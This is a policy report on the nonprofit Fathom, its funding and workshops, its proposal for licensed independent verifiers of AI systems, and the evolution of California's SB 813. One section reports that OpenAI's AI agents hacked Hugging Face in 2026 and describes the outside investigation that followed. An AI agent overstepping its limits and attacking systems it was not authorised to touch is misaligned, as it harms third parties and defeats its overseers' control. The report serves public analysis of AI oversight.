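# Fathom, the Ashby Workshops and independent verification organizations for AI

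## Fathom's founders, money and Ashby Workshops

Fathom is a nonprofit in San Francisco that designs policies for artificial intelligence (AI) and tries to persuade governments to adopt them. Its main proposal is a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that government licenses or designates to assess the risks of AI systems made by others. Under the plan in Fathom's *Approach*, government sets the outcomes it wants, for example on safety or privacy, and competing IVOs check whether products meet them. A product that passes would gain a market advantage and some protection in court.

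Fathom sponsored California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside organization that proposes and promotes it, and its author is the legislator who carries it. When the legislature passed SB 813 at the end of August, Fathom (2026) named Senator Jerry McNerney as the author and itself as the sponsor. A sponsor has no vote, but it often supplies the idea and much of the text, so it matters who runs Fathom, who funds it and who stands to gain from its proposals.

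### Founders and leaders

Blake Pierson, Andrew Freedman and Julie Crabill launched Fathom on July 23, 2024. Pierson, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, became chief executive, Freedman became chief strategic officer, and Crabill, a communications specialist, took charge of communications. In the launch release, Fathom (2024) announced $25 million in funding, plans for an annual summit, and a research network beginning with centers at two policy institutes, RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). It also announced a poll in which most voters wanted the federal government to help set safeguards for AI but did not trust it to govern AI properly.

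Freedman's earlier career is the most relevant to the IVO proposal. He worked for nearly three years on the new recreational cannabis market in Colorado, the first US state to open shops for it, and then built a business advising other states, according to Governing's profile *For This Pot Guy, States Are His Biggest Customers*. *The Big Questions Facing Federal Cannabis Legalization*, a podcast from the law firm Perkins Coie, introduced him as Colorado's first "cannabis czar" and as executive director of the Coalition for Cannabis Policy, Education, and Regulation, which the news site Marijuana Moment describes as backed by alcohol and tobacco interests. He also led coalition work in technology and newly regulated sectors as a partner at Forbes Tate Partners, a government affairs firm in Washington, according to his biography in CSIS's *A New Vision for Advancing AI Governance with Andrew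 Freedman* (2025). He still builds coalitions, and in *Campaigns in Emerging Issues*, a talk posted online by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, he used his cannabis years to explain how unlikely allies can work together on AI.

He says he learned in Colorado that rules for a new industry must be easy to change. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, a podcast episode from July 2025, he gave the example of edibles, foods that contain cannabis. Regulators had not foreseen the problems edibles would bring, but they could go back and change the rules, which was the strength of the system. He argued that AI will be harder to predict than cannabis, so guardrails that look sensible today may make no sense in six months. He also complained that when detailed rules come from above, a company passes them to its compliance department, which ticks the boxes and stays out of the way of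 the business side.

Colorado's experience is a good argument for rules that someone can revise quickly. It is a much weaker argument for giving that job to private bodies such as IVOs, because in Colorado the state itself wrote and rewrote the rules.

Pierson was still chief executive on October 21, 2025, when Fathom (2025) announced that its staff had more than doubled. The new hires came from both parties. Shana Mansbach had advised Secretary of State Antony Blinken and written campaign speeches for Kamala Harris, and Max Docksey had held senior roles at the Republican National Committee. A year later, Fathom (2026) added an Executive Council with former governors from both parties.

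By then the leadership had changed. Fathom's current staff page lists Freedman as chief executive and Bri Treece as president, and doesn't list Pierson or Crabill. The change probably came after mid-February 2026, when *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, still gave Freedman his old title (Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman, 2026). Treece was previously chief operations officer of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce society-wide risks from AI, and founded its advocacy arm, according to CSIS's *A Deep Dive Into IVOs with Fathom's Bri Treece*. Fathom now calls her a co-founder, although she was not among the three founders named in its launch release. The staff page doesn't explain the difference.

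### Income, donors and the lobbying arm

Fathom took in $12.1 million in 2024, almost all of it in contributions, and spent $5.8 million. These figures come from Cause IQ's *Fathom Ai*, a profile based on Fathom's Form 990, the annual return that American nonprofits file with the IRS. Fathom held about $7.3 million in assets at the end of the year.

The contributions amount to less than half of the $25 million that Fathom announced at its launch. Fathom had not received the rest earlier, since for 2023 it filed only the short notice meant for nonprofits with very small receipts. The announced sum may have included commitments for later years, but the launch release gave no breakdown to confirm this.

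Fathom's donors remain undisclosed. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, "including frontier labs and the FAANG companies" (Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google), or from foreign entities tied to "countries of concern". Its home page, *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI*, still carried this statement in late October 2026, with no donors named beside it. American law allows this, because a public charity must publish its tax return but may remove its contributors' names. A private foundation must list the grants it makes, so a gift from one would appear in the foundation's own return, but a gift from an individual would leave no such record.

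The policy is an incomplete safeguard because it excludes companies but not people who made their fortunes at those companies or still own large stakes in them. Whether Fathom has such donors is unknown, and only a list of names could settle it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside audits of the most advanced AI models, has disclosed more about its funding. It named its main funders when it opened in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that they included Fathom, and that AVERI had also accepted gifts from current and former non-executive employees of leading AI companies.

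Fathom has a separate body for lobbying, Meridian Governance, Inc. Fathom is a 501(c)(3), a charity that can receive tax-deductible donations but may lobby only to a limited extent. Meridian is a 501(c)(6), the status used by trade associations and chambers of commerce, and may lobby much more freely. In the filing that Cause IQ summarizes, Fathom stated that any lobbying goes through Meridian and that none took place in 2024, the year before the campaign for SB 813 began. Fathom has also taken positions under its own name. CalMatters' *Fathom*, an entry in a database of California legislation, records its support for SB 813 and for AB 1405, a bill on the registration of AI auditors.

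Meridian's funders are not public either, and this is the larger of the two gaps. 501(c)(6) organizations commonly rely on dues from companies, and Fathom's promise to refuse corporate money mentions only Fathom, the charity, and not Meridian, which does the lobbying. The promise would mean more if Fathom extended it to Meridian or published Meridian's sources of income.

### Grants, advisers and partners

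Fathom also makes grants. Kindora, a database for fundraisers, lists eight totaling $1,557,500, a little over a quarter of what Fathom spent that year.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Other links to Fathom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $1,000,000 | Its AI program | Its president attended the Ashby Workshops in 2025 and 2026 |
| Aspen Institute | $300,000 | Aspen Digital, its technology program | Fathom lists the Aspen Ideas Festival as a partner |
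| The Creative Coalition | $67,500 | A dinner for entertainment industry leaders | |
| Credo 23 Foundation | $50,000 | A film festival | |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $50,000 | General support | Its head and one of its senior fellows are Fathom affiliates; listed partner |
| Harvard Kennedy School | $50,000 | A research lab on democracy | The lab's director is a Fathom affiliate |
| Effective Institutions Project | $20,000 | Advice to grantmakers | |
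| The Future Society | $20,000 | The Athens Roundtable, a conference | Listed partner |

The grants are almost certainly from 2024, although Kindora dates them to 2025. Kindora's totals for Fathom's revenue, spending and assets match those Cause IQ takes from the 2024 return, and Cause IQ also lists eight grants, with the same three at the top.

The "affiliates" in the table are outside experts whom Fathom lists beside its staff. They include Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning, and Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official. Several have more than one tie. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the academic idea behind IVOs. Her CV (Hadfield 2026) lists a post as senior adviser to Fathom since 2025 and a part-time research position at Google, whose AI models an IVO might one day assess.

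Dean Ball, whose ideas also shaped the proposal, was among the first Fathom Fellows. Fathom set up the fellowship in January 2025 and asked him to work out private governance (Fathom, 2025), in which private bodies write or apply the detailed rules under government supervision. He soon left for the White House, where he helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan. When he returned to the fellowship, he was also a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, which had received a Fathom grant.

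Gregory Allen, an adviser to Fathom since its launch, interviewed Freedman about SB 813 on CSIS's podcast in April 2025. CSIS noted that its own general funds had paid for the episode, and its biography of Freedman disclosed his job. Ties of this kind are common in Washington, and $50,000 is unlikely to buy anyone's opinion. But the ties matter when legislators count endorsements of IVOs. Hadfield, Ball and the Foundation for American Innovation all have ties to Fathom, so praise from all three does not amount to three independent endorsements.

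The companies and nonprofits that test AI systems for others have a more commercial interest. Fathom's *Partnerships* lists BABL AI, which audits and certifies AI systems; the audit firm Eticas; the evaluation groups Transluce and Humane Intelligence; and Armilla AI, which insures and tests AI products. A law that rewards companies for passing an outside check would bring such organizations business, and some of them could apply to become IVOs. Treece has a similar link, since FAR.AI's *Bri Treece* lists her as a director, and Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, named FAR.AI as one of the groups he would like to see act as a private regulator. AVERI differs because it does not intend to carry out audits.

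Two job titles at Fathom suggest that its work with these organizations goes beyond policy. It employs a vice president of "AI Assurance Provider Services" (assurance is the industry's term for testing and auditing) and a director of "Member Services". Fathom does not explain either job or say who the members are. The closest it comes is to say, in an account of its approach, that it is working with evaluation providers and "demand-side organizations", presumably the businesses that would buy or require such checks, to build up the market before legislation arrives. IVOs cannot exist unless someone does this work, but it also means that Fathom is promoting the industry whose members would be licensed under the laws it proposes. Fathom ought to say whether it charges them for its services.

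### The Ashby Workshops

Fathom's annual summit is named after W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it has to counter. A thermostat that can only switch a heater on or off can keep a room comfortable on cold and mild days, but not on hot ones. Adding an air conditioner gives it a third response, so it can keep the room comfortable on all three kinds of day. In *AI's Role in Modern Society*, his account of attending the first meeting, Gleeson described the law as the meeting's premise and the reason its guest list was so mixed.

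The first Ashby Workshops took place in January 2025 at the Salamander Resort in Middleburg, Virginia, about an hour from Washington. Fathom invited 180 people. According to *The Ashby Workshops*, Fathom's website for the 2026 event, the invitees included Bengio, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, RAND's president Jason Matheny, and the former Republican congressmen Patrick McHenry and Mick Mulvaney. The program had talks, panels, small groups on single issues, and team exercises on what to do next.

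Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2025) reports especially strong agreement among guests that the United States must lead the world in AI and that the public needs education about it. Guests also wanted faster permits for energy projects, better security at AI companies, and methods and secure test sites for outside evaluations of advanced models. They disagreed on whether to look for talent first through immigration or at home. Many, "if not most", favored testing requirements to address the most extreme risks early, while others feared that rules based on today's models would soon be out of date.

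Fathom later credited this meeting with helping to launch the IVO model, but licensed private verifiers do not appear among the shared conclusions in its report. The closest idea is a suggestion from some guests that market incentives could make developers compete on safety. Several workshop groups favored strong liability for AI systems that fail to work as intended and cause harm. By contrast, in an article written for Fathom after the meeting, Freedman proposed that certified companies should receive a defense against lawsuits over injury and property damage, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The guests' discussions may well have inspired the proposal, but the report does not show that they endorsed it.

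After two and a half hours in a workshop on liability, Gleeson compared AI with finance. American brokers are subject to the law, the Securities and Exchange Commission and FINRA, a body that the industry itself pays for and that had 4,200 employees in 2023. He wondered whether AI companies might set up something similar, with power to investigate harm and impose fines, to keep government from going further. Fathom's design differs in requiring verifiers to be independent of the industry. Gleeson liked the event overall. The usual speakers had not dominated, and he left hoping to work with people he had met. He wrote that nobody there argued for halting AI, but that there was a pervasive sense that it was advancing without the safeguards other industries have.

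Fathom, the organizer, reports that nine out of ten guests would recommend the event to a peer and that the same share found "immense value" in the connections they made. It does not say how many people answered.

The second meeting ran from February 2 to 4, 2026, at the same resort. Fathom's *The Paradoxes of Urgency* (2026) reports over 150 participants. The speakers list included policy staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the companies whose money Fathom refuses still have a place in its discussions. The list also included the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein; executives from JPMorgan Chase and Target; a Catholic priest; and the actress Alicia Vikander. Hadfield, Ball, Allen and AVERI's founder Miles Brundage also attended.

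Fathom held this meeting under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Outsiders can learn which arguments came up and, from the published list, who was invited to speak. They cannot learn who made which argument unless the speaker agreed to be quoted or went on the record, as Hadfield and Freedman did in the Lawfare podcast they recorded there. They also cannot check Fathom's summary against a transcript or tell whether a remark Fathom printed was typical of the discussion. The 2025 report does distinguish strong consensus from the views of "some" guests, but Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) does not indicate how many people supported its recommendations.

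With that caution, the 2026 report gives a fair idea of the sessions. National security specialists from the three AI companies agreed that they struggle to convey to politicians and the public how fast the technology is moving. Former White House officials from the Biden and Trump administrations agreed on the stakes but disagreed about risk. One thought the evidence of continued progress justified measures such as export controls, while the other wanted policy to stay flexible. In a simulated negotiation between the United States and China, the players concluded that the best time for diplomacy might be when the United States has an advantage, because China would then have the most to gain from talks. They also found that they could not negotiate abroad until they had agreed on a policy at home. Another group responded to a scenario in which AI could replace every job by 2030. They first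 discussed unemployment insurance and retraining, and eventually asked what purpose human participation in the economy serves.

The report's recommendations are broader than the previous year's. Fathom calls for action on child safety and fraud, support for workers before there is agreement on how quickly jobs will disappear, legal protection for researchers who test AI systems, and measures of success that include people's agency and relationships. Its first recommendation is independent verification, with IVOs as the concrete framework. That recommendation is best read as Fathom's own view, since Fathom wrote the report and had been promoting IVOs for about a year.

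The workshop on children came closest to testing the idea. Its participants designed an independent body, much like an IVO with one specialty, that would rate AI products for children and have access to the companies' proprietary data. They then concluded that the most dangerous conversations children will have with AI are those that nobody designing a rating system will anticipate and no regulator will see in time.

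## How independent verification is meant to work, and where it could fail

Fathom argues that legislatures and agencies move more slowly than AI technology and often lack the expertise to judge it, while companies have too much at stake to judge the safety of their own products. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that one body build an AI system, another test it, and a third set the standard it has to meet.

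### What Fathom's polls show

Fathom has used polls to argue that the public sees the same problem. In the poll it announced at its launch, Fathom (2024) surveyed 1,515 registered voters online from July 1 to 5, 2024. It found that 66% thought government had a role in developing guardrails for AI, while 20% wanted it to stay out of the way. But 57% did not trust the government to do this properly. Most worried that it lacked the expertise (83%) and that policymakers were too slow (79%).

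Fathom also asked whom people would trust to make sure AI develops with proper guardrails, and repeated the question in later surveys with different options. A blank cell in the table means Fathom gave no figure for that option that year.

| | July 2024 | Aug.–Sept. 2025 | Jan.–Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,515 | 2,036 | 2,036 |
| A public-private coalition | 65% | | |
| Independent experts | | 56% | 71% |
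| AI companies | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| Federal government or its agencies | 45% | 42% | 51% |
| Elected officials in Washington | 39% | 35% | 37% |

The 65% for a coalition is weak evidence for IVOs. The coalition in the question included AI companies alongside scholars and policy experts, but the IVOs Fathom later proposed have to be independent of the industry. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. When interviewers for Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) asked whether government and tech companies could work together on guardrails, only 43% were confident that they could. In the summary of that survey, trust in "the federal government" is 35%, but in the detailed results this figure is for elected officials. Federal agencies, the more likely alternative to an IVO, were trusted by 42%.

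Trust in experts, companies and agencies rose by 9 to 15 points for each group in the roughly five months between the last two surveys. Such a large rise in all three may reflect a change in the questions or the sample as much as a change in opinion.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the idea and 17% a negative one. Fathom's summary doesn't include the question, but it describes an IVO as an independent, expert-led organization that checks whether AI systems meet safety criteria, which few people would object to. A harder test would be to tell respondents that a company might choose and pay its own verifier, and that its customers might then find it harder to sue the company.

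The 2026 survey came closer to such a test because it presented popular principles alongside their possible downsides. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, 86% rated verification as important "even if it slows innovation", and 87% wanted accountability for harm even if companies faced liability risks. The second figure is hard to reconcile with a plan that originally offered certified companies protection from lawsuits.

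Support weakened when people had to choose between two goods. Axios, with which Fathom first shared the results, reported in *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% if it meant the United States would cede control. Nine in ten said it was important to verify that AI products for children are safe before anyone uses them, but the public split when Fathom offered faster release with continued monitoring as the alternative. This trade-off is the most relevant to IVOs because checking a product before launch takes time.

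Fathom commissioned these polls and chose the questions. Forbes Tate Partners, where Freedman used to be a partner, conducted the 2026 survey. Fathom noted in its press release for that survey, *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*, that state lawmakers were considering independent verification at the time. These are good reasons to look at other polls, but they don't make the numbers wrong, and a Democratic and a Republican pollster both worked on the first survey.

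Those polls confirm that people want oversight but don't settle who should provide it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters favored a careful approach, with little agreement on who should regulate. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" very capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common answer, ahead of multinational and public-private partnerships. Operating AI is a different job from checking it, so this is only indirect evidence about whom people would trust to check it. The public wants someone competent and independent to watch over AI, but none of these polls shows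 that people prefer licensed private verifiers to alternatives such as a public agency with enough experts.

### From regulatory markets to IVOs

The idea is older than Fathom. Hadfield introduced a general version in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, and she and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments face a technical deficit because they struggle to turn laws into technical requirements. They also argue that leaving the requirements to industry creates a democratic deficit, because many of the decisions are about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for efficiency.

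The proposed solution is a regulatory market. The government sets an outcome, such as a ceiling on fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve that outcome, and requires companies to buy the services of one. The regulators decide how to do the work. One that oversees banks might build software to sample their transactions automatically, and competition would reward it for finding a cheaper or better method.

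Freedman describes how Fathom arrived at its own version in *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*. Concern at the 2025 Ashby Workshops about outdated rules led him to private regulators, which could correct their mistakes faster than a legislature. He also found encouragement in the history of time zones. By the mid-1800s, North America had at least 144 local times, which caused missed trains and collisions. The railroads created time zones by agreement in 1883, and the federal government wrote them into law only 35 years later. His other main example is the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose members have developed the internet's technical standards since 1986.

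These precedents show that private groups can write good rules quickly, but they offer little evidence about whether private bodies can police companies. A railroad that kept its own time would have endangered its own trains, so each company had a reason to follow the common standard. An AI developer, however, may gain by avoiding a strict safety test. The railroads also made their own rules, and Fathom rejects that kind of self-regulation for AI.

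Dean Ball proposed a version for the most advanced models in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Companies that joined would be protected from tort claims, which are lawsuits seeking compensation for harm. Private regulators would compete with one another, and the market as a whole would compete with ordinary litigation, because existing law would remain in place.

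Fathom combined these ideas in the multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO). Freedman says advisers recommended starting with tort law because every state has it and a standard of care defined in one state can influence the others. Tort law also covers physical injury and property damage, though not every harm AI might cause.

When MROs were later renamed IVOs, their job changed too. An MRO would have developed best practices and certified companies against them. In Fathom's current description, government sets the safety standards and the IVO only tests against them. This answers part of the democratic objection if government can write standards precise enough to test. If it writes only "reasonably safe", the IVO will have to decide what that means, much as an MRO would have.

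Fathom also made participation voluntary, whereas Hadfield and Clark's market would require every company in a regulated field to buy oversight. A voluntary scheme is easier to pass into law, but the most careless developers have the least reason to join it.

### The steps from license to certificate

Fathom's descriptions from 2025 and 2026 differ in detail but follow the same order.

1. Government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a low risk that a chatbot encourages self-harm.
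2. A public authority licenses several verifiers. In the Fathom plan for MROs this was the state attorney general, who would license only bodies that were sufficiently independent from industry and had technical and legal credibility.
3. A developer opts in and gives a verifier the information it needs.
4. The verifier assesses the system, asks for changes where it finds risks, and continues to monitor it.
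5. A developer that passes gets a certificate to show customers, along with some legal benefit.
6. The verifier can withdraw the certificate if the developer stops complying, and government can revoke the verifier's license if the verifier neglects its work.

The legal benefit has weakened over time. Freedman first proposed an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. Fathom now describes the benefit as a rebuttable presumption of compliance, which a court accepts until the other side disproves it, or simply as evidence that the company can use in court.

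The third and fourth steps are harder than they look. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) distinguish what developers know about how they built and tested a model from what the businesses using the model know about complaints and failures. A verifier may need both kinds of information, and sometimes nobody has collected the information on complaints and failures. They recommend that the verifier write down its questions, methods and required evidence before testing begins, and that an arbitrator settle disputes over access. If a company withholds something important, the verifier should be able to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

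They also want each finding to cover one version of a system in one use. The same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an outside check. A new version would need a new review. This is sensible, but it makes certification a recurring cost for a developer that updates its models often.

The bargain looks different to each party:

| Party | What it could gain | What it risks |
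|---|---|---|
| Government | Expertise it does not have to hire, with control over goals and licenses | Licensing verifiers whose work it cannot judge |
| Developer | Customers' trust and a better position in court | Fees, delay, leaked secrets and a damaging report |
| Verifier | Fees and a place in a restricted market | Loss of its license, or dependence on a few large clients |
| Users and people harmed | Safer products and a label they can rely on | False reassurance, and a harder case to win if something goes wrong |

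### When the developer pays the verifier

A verifier that depends on fees from developers has a reason to please them. In an invented example, a developer can choose between a strict and a lenient verifier, each charging $1 million a year. The developer's new product has a fault that the strict verifier would find, and delaying the release to fix it would cost $5 million. The lenient verifier would pass the product at once. Both certificates bring the same legal benefit, so the developer saves $5 million by choosing the lenient verifier.

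The strict verifier now sees clients leaving. If it relaxed its standards, it could win four more of them and earn an extra $4 million. Its license is worth $20 million in future earnings, which it would lose if government found out. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $2 million, and leniency pays. With a 30% chance, the expected loss is $6 million, and it is better to stay strict. The break-even point is 20%. In general, leniency pays unless

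p × V > F,

where p is the chance of being caught, V is the value of the license and F is the extra fees from being lenient.

This leaves out professional pride and reputation. Customers or insurers might learn which certificates are reliable and reward developers that hold them. But if a court gave every licensed verifier's certificate the same weight, developers would have less reason to seek a reliable one.

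Kalkar and colleagues point to a similar problem in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk.

Clark and Hadfield anticipated the objection in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, writing that private regulators would not compete on quality because each would have to achieve the government's outcomes to keep its license. This works where government can measure the outcome, for example by counting fraudulent transactions every month and comparing one regulator's clients with another's. Rare disasters, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, happen too seldom to be measured this way. Years without an accident could mean that the verifiers are good or that everyone has been lucky,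 so p stays low until a disaster happens.

Government can raise p by reviewing the verifiers' work. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the licensing body re-examine a random sample of assessments, along with high-stakes cases and those that draw credible complaints. The US board that oversees company auditors reviews parts of their work in a similar way. Reviewing a sample is a smaller job than testing every product, but it still takes people who can recognize a bad test, and Fathom's argument starts from the premise that government lacks expertise.

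Conflict-of-interest rules would help less with this problem. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests making verifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop verifiers from selling advice to the companies they assess. These rules deal with shareholdings, loyalties and side business, but the lenient verifier in the example has none of these and still gains from keeping its client happy.

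Pooled funding deals with F itself. Under the plan from Kalkar and colleagues, the law would require companies to pay into a fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the verifier. A developer could no longer reward a lenient verifier with more business. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a similar clearinghouse. This is the best of the three replies, but it removes much of the market from the idea, since verifiers would compete for the administrator's approval rather than for customers. It also fits poorly with a voluntary scheme, because a developer that dislikes its assigned verifier can leave.

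Whatever the source of the money, the outcome depends on what government rewards, and a license alone does not guarantee vigilance. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a regulatory market as a game in which AI companies choose among private regulators and government sets the regulators' incentives. According to its subtitle, "vigilant incentives" help such markets improve safety.

### Too few tests and too few assessors

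An honest verifier could still fail if its tests don't work. Kalkar and colleagues, who work in AI evaluation, write that the field lacks bodies to certify evaluators and validated methods for many of the questions an IVO would face. Few people are qualified to do the work, and many of them work for leading AI companies or their contractors. Many also share social circles and ideas about which risks matter, so they may miss the same things.

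Weak tests also make the payment problem worse. When a certified product causes harm, a lenient verifier can claim that no available test would have found the fault. If the government cannot show otherwise, it will struggle to revoke the verifier's license.

The market's defenders can reply that demand will create supply, and that people will train as assessors once there are jobs for them. Hadfield and Clark expect licensed regulators to invest in new testing technology that the public sector is unlikely to build. Both are plausible in the long run, but that leaves open what a certificate should be worth in the meantime.

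Kalkar and colleagues propose a more cautious answer, in which government would license verifiers only for work that assessors can do now and add requirements as methods improve. A body qualified to assess AI tutors would not automatically be allowed to assess cyber capabilities. Evaluators would take proficiency tests, sometimes hidden among their ordinary cases, as forensic laboratories do. Verifiers would have to disclose when no reliable method exists.

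The legal benefit should follow the same timetable. A court can reasonably give weight to a test with a known error rate, but it has much less reason to presume that a company acted properly if nobody has established how accurate the test it passed is.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

An investigation in 2026 illustrates the demands and limits of outside scrutiny. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behavior. The investigation followed an incident and was not a certification, but an IVO would need much the same things from a developer.

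Three researchers carried out the investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Their analysis ran to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They could get through so much material because they used AI to help. METR (2026) estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, excluding salaries. Few small consultancies could afford that for a single case.

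METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but OpenAI supplied the credits free. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, adds that the researchers used a model from the same family as one involved in the incident. If related models share a blind spot, the analysis could share it too. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported the researchers' own warning that relying on OpenAI's credits and on AI could weaken the investigation.

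OpenAI also controlled the scope of the inquiry, limiting it to June 26 through July 13. METR lists OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes among the subjects left out. OpenAI could redact the report as well, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. That statement is reassuring, but readers cannot check it because they cannot see what OpenAI removed.

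The case suggests that a verifier can refuse a fee and still not be independent. A pooled fund would have to pay for computing as well as salaries, and a verifier would need a legal right to the evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are already tensions over what those evaluators may publish.

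## California's SB 813, from liability shield to voluntary scheme

Fathom's proposal reached the California legislature in early 2025 as SB 813, and Senator McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, amended it several times over the next year and a half. The first version protected developers from lawsuits if they submitted to private certification. The law that Governor Newsom signed offers almost no such protection, and developers do not have to use the expert auditors designated under it.

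| | March 2025 | After the April 2025 amendments | June 2026 | Law signed September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards | Each MRO, in its own plan | Each MRO, within baseline state rules | A state commission | The Government Operations Agency identifies existing standards |
| Who designates verifiers | Attorney General | Attorney General | Business and Consumer Services Agency | Government Operations Agency |
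| What a developer gains | A certificate and near-total immunity | A certificate and a better starting position in court | A way to show that its product exceeds the legal minimum | An audit by a state-designated expert |
| Effect in court | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct | Rebuttable presumption of due care | No special weight | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

### The liability shield

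Under the March 2025 version, a private body would apply to the state Attorney General to become an MRO, submitting a plan for certifying AI models and applications. The plan would have to explain how the MRO would audit developers, deal with severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and decide when an update needed a new certificate. The Attorney General would decide whether to approve the applicant after judging its staff, methods and independence from the AI industry, but could not change the plan, so each MRO would in effect write its own standards.

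Certification was an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. In his article for Fathom, Freedman had proposed a narrower defense that did not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 29 hearing, used a hypothetical case to explain the effect. A developer gets its self-driving software certified and sells it to a company that runs a fleet of cars. The company notices serious faults but sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not hold either company liable, because the defense covered anyone sued over a certified product. The MRO might lose its designation, but that would not compensate the family.

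The staff argued that the defense would also make such deaths more likely. California law normally makes people and companies pay for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so they have a financial reason to look for dangers. With the defense, a company using a certified product would be legally safer not looking, because knowing about a danger could help prove intentional misconduct. Developers would have little reason to do more than their certificate required. The staff contrasted SB 813 with SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, which would have set a minimum for safety rather than a maximum.

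The pedestrian case is a stronger argument against protecting the fleet company than against protecting the developer. An MRO could require the developer to keep testing its software and withdraw the certificate if the developer stopped. It had no such power over the fleet company, which would have received the same protection even though nobody had checked how it used the cars.

### Arguments over the 2025 bill

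Consumer groups and business groups opposed the bill for different reasons. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent plaintiffs, argued that the shield was unnecessary because a company that met an MRO's good standards could already use that in court to argue that it had been careful. The group also argued that injured people should not lose their claims because a company had met poor standards.

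Three civil society groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity, argued that a developer would escape liability if its certified AI drone accidentally shot down a passenger plane, even if the MRO had already begun to withdraw the certificate. They also objected to giving private bodies public authority under directions as loose as "acceptable mitigation of risk". They wanted legislators to regulate AI directly, like other dangerous products.

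The California Chamber of Commerce also complained about vague terms, including "heightened care" and "significant harm", and doubted that the Attorney General's office had the right technical expertise. The Chamber and TechNet, a technology trade association, objected to keeping industry out of the MROs. TechNet wanted California to rely on established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

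The vagueness complaint was the more serious of the two, because the vague terms would have determined who could grant immunity. Keeping companies out of the MROs was the point of independent verification, and an MRO could still have asked the companies' engineers for advice.

On the other side, a group of academics and civil society experts agreed with Fathom that independent experts could keep up with AI better than traditional agencies. They added that legal clarity would encourage companies to comply. Signatories of an open letter supporting the bill included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and Yoshua Bengio, a Fathom affiliate.

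AI's rapid development is a reason to let experts write the rules, but not to take away injured people's legal claims. The argument for the shield was that developers needed an incentive to seek certification, which was voluntary and cost money. The committee's staff thought the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough. Nobody had tried either incentive on AI developers, so neither side could show how large an incentive was needed.

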